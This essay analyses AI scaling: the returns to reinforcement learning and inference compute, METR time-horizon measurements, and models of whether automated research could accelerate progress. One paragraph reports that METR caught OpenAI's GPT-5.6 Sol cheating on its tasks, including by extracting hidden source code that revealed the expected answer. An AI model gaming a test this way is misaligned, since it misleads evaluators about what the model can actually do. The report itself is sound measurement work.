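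The two shapes are easy to confuse because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight. Differentiating Khatri and colleagues' formula shows that a small proportional increase in compute helps most halfway up the curve and less towards both ends. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which models pretraining and RL together, warns for this reason that slopes measured very early in a run or near saturation are too low and hard to predict.

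The choice of measure matters as much here as it did for pretraining. Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small networks to play two video games. Raw scores in small runs did not predict those in large ones. The researchers then rated the agents on the Elo scale used in chess, where the winner was the agent that scored higher from the same starting situation. The rating rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, an agent trained with ten times the compute of its opponent would win about four times out of five. The relation still held at up to a hundred times the compute of the runs used to fit it. But the researchers argue that not every environment will have a scaling law, since in one game the best model size did not grow steadily with compute.

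### Ord's estimates and the reply

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the least favourable estimate of how much RL improves performance. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The gain from RL was roughly half as large, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute.

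Ord checked this against later models. OpenAI's training curve for o1 and o3 rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. With about ten times o1's RL compute, o3 matched o1's scores using a third as many tokens, as the ratio predicts.

To compare RL with pretraining, he borrows two older estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Each early GPT model used about a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Combining the ratios, he gets about a millionfold increase in RL compute to match the gain from one of those generations. This is the shakiest step, because one of the borrowed estimates comes from board games and both predate reasoning models.

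Ord's argument about how much compute RL needs doesn't depend on that conversion. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining budget, an increase of about 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, which xAI's published chart suggests happened with Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the one after that by about 9.2. Ord wrote in November 2025 that a further tenfold or hundredfold increase in RL might still bring a jump or two in reasoning ability, but that scaling it beyond that would require large increases in total compute.

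That would leave inference, which a company pays for every time somebody uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) described the shift from larger training runs towards more inference as it began. In one comparison of two Anthropic models, Ord found that reasoning training gave a modest improvement when the length of the answer stayed the same. Most of the gain came from the model becoming able to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Automated researchers would incur this cost every day they worked, and a company with a fixed number of chips would have to choose between running more researchers and letting each one think for longer.

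Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of RL's benefit comes through longer reasoning, but disputes how bad the returns are and how long the inference costs last. OpenAI left the absolute compute figures off its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. A better method can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' results, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the strongest method as with an earlier standard one, though these runs used far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was a tiny part of the budget.

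The cost of a capability also falls quickly once it exists. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls five- to tenfold a year, but cautions that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other use.

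Apart from the objection that the data are thin, these replies appeal to better methods. They are good reasons to doubt Ord's pessimism about AI progress as a whole, but they do much less to show that growing compute is enough when methods stay the same. With fixed methods, RL and inference both seem to need exponentially more compute for steady gains, and the early increases in RL, which took little compute, can't be repeated. If automated researchers keep finding better methods, the slopes Ord measured will soon be out of date, but then the progress won't come from compute alone.

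### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, even counting RL, though OpenAI has not published the figures. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used an unusually large pretraining run for GPT-4.5, then got better value from applying more RL and other later-stage training to a smaller model.

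GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4.5. Ho and colleagues give it a capability score of 2.65, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a gap of about 13 points on the current index. OpenAI made this gain in under six months with a smaller training run than GPT-4.5's. Scaling up GPT-4.5's recipe to reach the same score would have taken about 8 times its compute with the slope of 6.5, or 28 times with the slope from the Meta families.

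Part of that gap comes from inference. GPT-5 got its score while reasoning at length, which GPT-4.5 was not trained to do, and training compute doesn't include the compute used to generate those extra tokens. The rest came from methods, so the comparison is evidence against the idea that capability depends only on the size of the training run. It is much weaker evidence about growing compute with automated research, because OpenAI needed its experimental compute to find a method that worked on a smaller model. Epoch AI also expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, because the gains from adding RL to a model of modest size would diminish and OpenAI would then have reason to return to larger runs.

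## How compute growth translates into longer task horizons

Loss and test scores are poor guides to how much of a person's work a model could take over. METR's time horizon is a better guide because it is measured in hours of skilled human labour. Horizons have grown much faster than loss has fallen. They doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and have doubled roughly twice as fast since 2024. How much of this growth comes from compute depends on how much horizons change when compute grows but methods stay the same. The best direct estimate of this effect uses only two families of models.

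### How METR measures a horizon

METR first measures how long people take to do each task. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to finish as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that is less affected by one very slow attempt. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average but no background knowledge of the particular task. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

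An AI agent, meaning a model with its scaffolding, then attempts each task six times. METR checks the attempts for cheating and fits a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^k)

*P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The exponent *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, a task ten times as long has one-tenth the odds of success. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

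METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives several reasons not to read a horizon as a general measure of ability to do a job. A program can check the result of each task, which isn't true of most work, and agents do worse on messier tasks. Each task also has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a company could give them to a thousand copies of the model. More inference compute can replace a longer horizon for work that can be divided this way, but not for a long debugging job in which each fix reveals the next problem.

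In May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model succeeds at most of them, the curve fitted to its results crosses 50% at a task length beyond nearly all the data, where a small change in the success rate moves the crossing a long way. If a model's curve were as flat as the one METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, solving 60% of eight-hour tasks would give it a horizon of 16 hours, and solving 65% would give it a horizon of 23 hours.

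Cheating makes recent time-horizon measurements even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

### How fast horizons have grown

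*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported the seven-month doubling time and noted that growth may have sped up from 2024. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date, but an exponential fitted the measurements up to March 2025 much better than either.

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and reported a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. This figure is approximate because METR calculated it before March, when it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected recent readings. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* uses a recent doubling time of about three and a half months, which multiplies horizons by ten each year, compared with 3.3 at the old rate.

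METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

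Models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The fast trend therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, and nobody has shown a comparable trend for tasks that depend on judgement.

### Why small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks so much

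A long task gives a model many chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is *p*^*n*. Setting this equal to one half gives the length that the model completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, the model can manage 69 steps. At 99.5% it can manage 138, and at 99.9% it can manage 693. Going from 99% to 99.5% would raise the score on a test of single steps by only half a percentage point, but it halves the error rate, which doubles the length of task the model can manage.

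Akshit Sinha and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They also found that real mistakes are not independent, because a model is more likely to make one when its earlier mistakes are in the text it is working from. Making the model larger did not fix this, but training it to reason before answering did.

Real agents can also improve by getting better at noticing and repairing mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but repairs 80% of them, only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and it can manage about 350 steps. Repairing 90% doubles that, even if the agent makes just as many mistakes. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could improve this skill a good deal without much effect on how well the model predicts text.

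Ord proposed a continuous version of the same idea in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model, the agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a person. Success then declines like a radioactive material:

P(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time at one hour succeeds a quarter of the time at two. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon would be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

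METR's measurements allow a test because METR derives both horizons from a curve that doesn't assume constant risk. The table's figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (2025), and the 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR tested all three models on its older task suite.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant risk | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
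|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 290 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

The prediction is too high every time, by a factor of more than three for Opus 4.5. The error seems to come from assuming that tasks of the same length are equally risky. METR found that, among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the tasks were equally risky, GPT-5 should have succeeded on all six attempts or failed on all six for only 3–7% of them, not two thirds.

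So a horizon grows partly because models make fewer mistakes in work they can already do, and partly because they learn to do kinds of tasks they couldn't do before. The step-accuracy argument explains only the reduction in mistakes. The table also shows that the 50% and 80% horizons can grow at very different rates. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is about three times o3's, but its 80% horizon is only a third longer. METR describes the two trends as very similar over the whole series, so three models shouldn't be given too much weight. Still, a company that wanted dependable automated researchers would have seen much less progress in 2025 than the 50% horizon suggested.

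### From compute to horizons

None of this gives the rate at which compute lengthens horizons. Whitfill and colleagues derive one by assuming that the horizon, *Y*, is some smooth function of effective training compute:

Y = F(A·C)

*A* is algorithmic efficiency and *C* is training compute. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

g_Y = ε · (g_C + g_A)

where each *g* is a growth rate and ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute. They combine this with Jones's equation, with experimental compute as the only research input, so efficiency settles at a growth rate of *r* times that of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate *g*, then

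g_Y = ε · (1 + r) · g

Compute contributes in two ways, through larger training runs and through the experiments that improve methods. Halving *g* halves the growth of horizons if ε stays constant. The argument for a constant ε is indirect. Between 2019 and 2025, both horizons and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady rates, and the equation fits both trends only if ε did not change. A constant ε in turn requires *F* to be a power law.

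The model excludes software-only acceleration because it leaves out research labour. Whitfill and colleagues also tried including human researchers. Using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year, they calculated that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. However, this labour force grows at a fixed rate, while automated researchers get more productive as software improves.

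### The test on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant, models trained with the same recipe should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, and the lines for different recipes should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

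A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation across 30 data points when each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level. The line bent slightly at the top, possibly because Meta's largest models had too little training text for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this using the Chinchilla formula, the share rose to 95%.

The resulting elasticity of task horizon with respect to effective compute was 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the effective compute. Horizons respond to compute much more strongly than loss does. If the rate of fatal mistakes fell in proportion to reducible loss, ten times the compute would make the horizon only 1.4 times as long.

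OpenAI's history gives the figure some support. Its horizons and research compute grew at nearly the same rate, which requires ε(1 + *r*) to be close to 1. The value is 0.89 if ε is 0.454 and *r* is 0.95, an estimate from Ho and Whitfill that the paper uses for OpenAI. But two families are a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive. A straight line would also fit other theories in which ε is constant.

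In the earlier worked example, compute grows 3.3-fold a year. At this elasticity, the horizon would then double about every 15 months if methods didn't change. If human researchers improve the methods, effective compute grows 6.5-fold a year and the horizon doubles about every ten months. If AI automates the research, effective compute grows 75-fold a year and the horizon doubles about every four months. METR has already measured a doubling time close to four months, before any company has fully automated its research, so either the elasticity is too low for recent models or effective compute has grown much faster than most people think.

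### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues used their model to forecast what would happen if OpenAI's compute followed the company's own 2025 projections, which grow at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The slowdown would delay a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones have longer delays because more of the progress needed to reach them happens after the slowdown begins.

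The slight bend in the data could make these delays worse. A second version of the model, in which ε declines as compute grows, fits the Llama and Qwen data somewhat better and accounts for 97% of the variation. In this version, each doubling of the horizon needs a larger multiple of compute than the last, so slow compute growth causes longer delays. A one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

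So far, progress has sped up instead of slowing. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time would produce a 40-hour horizon in early 2028. If the November 2026 reading is right, models reached that horizon more than a year early. The two readings come from different task suites, so the comparison is loose, but an error in the task lengths would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. The gap shows that a forecast based on the 2019–2025 relationship can be badly wrong within a year or so, though it doesn't refute the claim that a compute slowdown would delay progress.

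### The faster trend against the model

The table shows how fast effective compute would have to grow to produce various doubling times if the elasticity is 0.454. The last column shows how much of that growth would have to come from algorithmic efficiency if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, in line with the long-run trend.

| Doubling time of the horizon | Yearly growth in the horizon | Effective compute needed, yearly growth | Algorithmic efficiency needed, yearly growth |
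|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 14-fold | 3-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 98-fold | 22-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 160-fold | 36-fold |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 520-fold | 115-fold |

The reasonable-looking result in the seven-month row isn't independent evidence for the model, because Whitfill and colleagues used the same calculation to infer that efficiency had grown about 3.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval about 2-fold to 37-fold). A 3.6-month doubling time would require a rate at the top of that interval, and an 89-day doubling time would require one far above it.

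Faster compute growth could close the gap, but it would have to be extreme. In the model, cutting the horizon doubling time from seven months to 3.6 requires compute to grow almost 19-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, which is nearly twice the logarithmic growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues also relied on the steady growth of horizons as one of the two facts from which they derived a constant elasticity. If horizon growth sped up and compute growth didn't, that derivation no longer works.

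**A higher elasticity** is one explanation. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning on long tasks. If agents trained this way gain more horizon length from the same increase in compute, the 0.454 elasticity is out of date. With efficiency growing 3.5-fold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, a 3.6-month doubling time requires an elasticity of about 0.84, and an 89-day doubling time requires about 1.03.

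The Epoch Capabilities Index gives another way to estimate the elasticity. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that a doubling of the 80% horizon corresponds to about five points on the index. Within Meta's model families, each natural-log unit of compute adds 4 points, which implies an elasticity of 0.55. The slope across all models is 6.5 points, which implies 0.90. The lower figure is the better estimate for unchanged methods, although it relies partly on the same Llama models as the 0.454 estimate.

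**Faster algorithmic progress** is the other main explanation, and the timing gives it some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures sped up around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have improved as much. Reinforcement learning was a new method, and in the model, a method that lengthens horizons with the same training compute counts as higher efficiency.

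More recently, AI systems that help with research may have contributed. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance and did not think extra compute explained it. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter. This speed-up began around October 2025, so it can't explain an acceleration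 that started in 2024.

From outside a company, a higher elasticity and faster algorithmic progress look almost the same, because both make horizons grow faster than the old relationship predicts. To separate them, somebody would have to train models of different sizes with the same current recipe and measure how the horizon rises across them. The difference matters for forecasts. If the elasticity has risen, each additional chip lengthens horizons more than it used to, even with no further discoveries. If algorithms have improved faster, the trend will last only as long as researchers keep finding comparable improvements.

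Elasticity and efficiency growth together could explain the trend without an extreme value for either. If the elasticity is 0.6 and efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest figure on Cunningham and colleagues' list, then a 4.5-fold yearly increase in training compute doubles task horizons about every 3.6 months. Some of this speed may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

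### Could it be the measurements?

Errors in METR's method affect the length of horizons more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. The growth rate could still be biased if METR happened to use more skilled people on harder tasks, since it would then have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

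The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth around 2024 may reflect models crossing this easy stretch. But o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, was already past it, and horizons kept growing quickly afterwards. The flat stretch could also have inflated the elasticity of 0.454, if some of the Llama and Qwen models had horizons within it. In that case the true elasticity at longer horizons is lower, which makes the recent trend harder to explain.

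A different objection, from *How to game the METR plot*, is that only 14 tasks fall in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two more successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Most of these tasks involve cybersecurity or machine-learning engineering, which OpenAI has openly trained its coding models to do. Companies may therefore have improved faster on METR's tasks than on software work in general. This can't fully explain the faster growth in horizons, because the Epoch Capabilities Index covers many other benchmarks and has also sped up. The index is rising by 15 points a year, and five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, which implies a doubling time of four months.

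Both measures still consist of tests with answers that a program can check. Naam compared them with the companies' records of real research tasks. From those records, he puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Even after a tenfold correction, the extrapolated horizon for OpenAI would be more than three times as long as the one from its records.

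The growth rate on real work is more informative about compute than the level. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. This estimate is crude because it uses only two data points for each month, and the mix of tasks may have changed as researchers got used to the agents. At the 80% success level, Naam finds much slower growth between June and October than the METR trend predicts, which resembles the difference between o3 and Opus 4.5.

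A five-month doubling time is much easier to reconcile with the Llama and Qwen result, an elasticity of 0.454. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency would have to grow about ninefold a year, which is within the range of published estimates. Compute growth with unchanged methods would still account for less than half of that progress, because on its own it would double the horizon only about once a year.

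## What longer horizons add to research, and what they cost to train

Longer horizons could speed up AI progress by letting AI systems do more of the research themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper by Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI, estimates how much they contribute when research is automated and compute is fixed. Jones's equation treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so his model separates which tasks AI can do from how much work it does.

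### Two requirements for acceleration

Research in this model consists of a large number of tasks. *Capability*, written α, is the share of them that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is the research output that AI gets from a unit of inference compute on those tasks. It differs from algorithmic efficiency, which concerns training compute. Doing a task better also counts as higher efficiency, because in the model a better result is equivalent to an adequate one produced with less compute.

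The number of human researchers, *L*, and the stock of chips stay fixed. Multiplying the chips by their efficiency gives the supply of AI labour, *X*, measured in human researchers. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), below 1, so too little work on some tasks holds back the rest. Research output, *R*, then has a labour limit and a human-task limit:

R ≤ L + X (labour limit)

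R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)) (human-task limit)

However much AI labour the company has, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. If σ is 0, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, and research can go at most ten times as fast as with people alone, as in the 100-day project described earlier. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline, the limit is about 370 times.

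If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes plentiful, but the tasks that still need people limit research. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks, and output can't rise above *L* + *X*. Efficiency gains are like growth in the number of AI researchers, and a fixed number can't sustain progress as ideas get harder to find.

To turn this into conditions, let each 1% improvement in AI technology raise efficiency by η% and shrink the human-only share of tasks by μ%. With λ and β as in Jones's equation, progress on fixed compute accelerates only if both of these hold:

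λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

Dividing the left side of each by the right gives the *efficiency returns* and the *capability returns*. The efficiency returns are the number of times the AI labour supply doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the capability returns are the same measure for the human-task limit. Both have to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, and the smaller one sets the long-run pace. The human-only share never reaches zero in this model, so acceleration depends on how fast that share shrinks and doesn't require full automation.

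### From task length to a share of research

Researchers have published estimates of efficiency growth, but nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks to show how many of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon instead, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The automated share then depends only on how research hours are spread across short and long tasks.

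For the long tasks, he assumes a *Pareto tail*, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than *T* is proportional to *T*^−*k*. A higher *k* means long tasks make up less of the work. He estimates *k* at 1.31 from the tasks METR uses to measure horizons. Each doubling of the horizon then multiplies the human-only share by 2^−1.31, or about 0.40, so AI takes over about 60% of the remaining work.

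The table starts from METR's tasks, where tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the total hours. It also shows the effect of an index of 0.52, the bottom of Tadepalli's range.

| Horizon | Human-only share of hours if *k* is 1.31 | Human-only share of hours if *k* is 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 74% | 74% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 52% |
| 16 hours | 12% | 36% |
| 32 hours | 5% | 25% |

The capability returns, r_C, follow from growth rates that researchers have measured:

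r_C = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

Here g_h is the growth rate of horizons, which Tadepalli takes from METR's 131-day doubling time since 2023. Because compute is fixed in his model, he multiplies g_h by *s*, the share of horizon growth that comes from better methods, which is 46% based on Whitfill and colleagues' estimates. The growth rate of research effort, g_R, comes from staff numbers at the leading companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by g_R.

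### What the simulations found

The baseline capability returns are 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the efficiency returns are 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both central estimates are above 1, so at face value they imply software-only acceleration, but only just.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of software-only acceleration, because it reflects the ranges he chose, and the historical data are too noisy to support a precise probability.

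The simulations are more useful for showing which input matters most, which is the rate of efficiency growth. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%.

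That rate is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, and three estimates from training share the rest equally. The lowest training estimate counts only improvements whose gain doesn't depend on scale. Dropping it and keeping the other weights in proportion would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.26. Counting experimental compute as part of research effort would instead lower them to 0.80. Reasonable choices about the same data can therefore put the returns above or below 1.

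The model doesn't otherwise include experimental compute, and Tadepalli acknowledges that a shortage of it could prevent acceleration even if both conditions held. He also leaves out acceleration from AI that chooses research directions better than any human, since in the model, that skill only raises efficiency on one task.

The efficiency result is less worrying for a company that keeps adding chips. New inference chips increase the supply of AI labour, as higher efficiency does, so they help meet the requirement closest to failing. They don't directly raise the human-task limit. To do that, the company has to use compute or better methods to train models that can do more of the tasks.

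### How secure is the capability estimate?

Tadepalli's baseline values for *k* and σ give capability returns of 3.45, but both values lie towards the favourable end of their ranges. The median return across the simulations is 2.01. Setting σ to 0 lowers the returns to about 1.35, and using the low value of *k* instead lowers them to about 1.37. Making both changes lowers them to about 0.5, which rules out acceleration.

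The index of 1.31 is estimated from only 15 tasks, those that took people more than four hours. If the data followed a Pareto tail, the index would be roughly the same wherever the tail started. Instead, it rises from 0.52 for tasks over one hour to 0.73 for tasks over two hours and 1.31 for tasks over four. Part of the rise is probably because no measured task took more than 18.5 hours, which makes long tasks look rarer than they are. Of the 31 tasks that METR puts at eight hours or more, only five have lengths measured by timing people.

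Tadepalli compares this with GDPval, a collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, the longest of which takes 605 hours. Its index, 1.34, is similar, but it counts tasks instead of hours, and he cautions that the two aren't directly comparable. In a pure Pareto distribution, switching to hours lowers the index by 1, because longer tasks contribute more hours each. GDPval's index would then be 0.34, so each doubling of the horizon would automate only about 21% of the remaining work, and the capability returns would be about 0.9. Most of these occupations have little to do with AI research, so this isn't a better estimate than 1.31, but it makes the capability condition look much less certain to hold.

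The company records also fit poorly. With *k* at 1.31, a horizon of 40 hours would leave people with less than 4% of research hours. METR's latest measurement is about that long, yet Anthropic rated only 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 as needing no more than high-level supervision. Companies may not hand over everything AI could do, and a horizon at 50% reliability is a low standard for delegating work, but the gap is still very large.

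Tadepalli's conditions depend on how fast the human share of the work shrinks, so an error in the level of that share matters less than an error in its rate of change. Anthropic's ratings cover 378 categories of work, but the company published only the totals, which allow a rough check of the rate. The automated share rose from 1% to 26% in about six months, which means the human share was shrinking at about 0.58 a year in logarithmic terms, compared with 2.5 in Tadepalli's calibration. Using 0.58 in his formula gives capability returns of about 0.8. Six months of ratings from one company can't settle the question, particularly if automation was still speeding up, but they don't support returns as high as 3.45.

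Length may also be the wrong measure of difficulty. Choosing the next experiment might take a researcher ten minutes but draw on years of experience, while a long data-cleaning job might need only patience. A strict cut-off by length doesn't fit GPT-5's uneven results on tasks of similar length. Tadepalli justifies the cut-off with Ord's constant-risk model, which overestimated 80% horizons in the comparison described earlier.

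METR's tasks also differ from research in that their scope is clear and they need little outside context. METR rates each task on 16 kinds of messiness found in real work. The average task has about three, and none has more than eight. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR found little evidence that progress was slower on somewhat more realistic tasks, but could not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work needed to automate software engineering. Horizons also differed greatly between fields. An AI research team needs many skills, and the ones that improve slowest will determine how long people remain necessary.

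### Do further doublings get easier?

Tadepalli's calculation assumes that horizons grow at a constant rate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thinks each doubling will probably take less progress than the one before. Its earlier *Timelines Forecast* for AI 2027 extended METR's trend to the horizon a "superhuman coder" would need. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) added an explicit parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling gets.

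The main argument that each doubling of the time horizon will get easier is that AI systems will eventually outperform people on coding tasks of every length. Their horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential trend never reaches. A related argument is that longer tasks eventually require few new skills. A ten-hour task may need planning and record-keeping that a one-hour task doesn't, but someone who can manage a one-year project probably has most of the skills for a ten-year one.

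Small differences in this parameter have large effects. Suppose that doubling the horizon takes a 4.6-fold increase in effective compute at first, as in Whitfill and colleagues' results, and that each later doubling takes 10% less logarithmic growth than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take ten times the logarithmic growth of the first, or about a four-million-fold increase in effective compute. If doublings never got easier, no finite increase would be enough. The difference is much smaller for nearer milestones. Going from a working week to a working year would take about a 930-fold increase if doublings got easier at this rate and about a 5,500-fold increase if they didn't.

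The AI Futures Project uses the horizon to forecast an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought this would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of this cut and partly because he now thought horizons were doubling every four months. In the December 2025 version, switching to a plain exponential had moved his date back five years, to 2034, but with four-month doublings it moved only to 2030.

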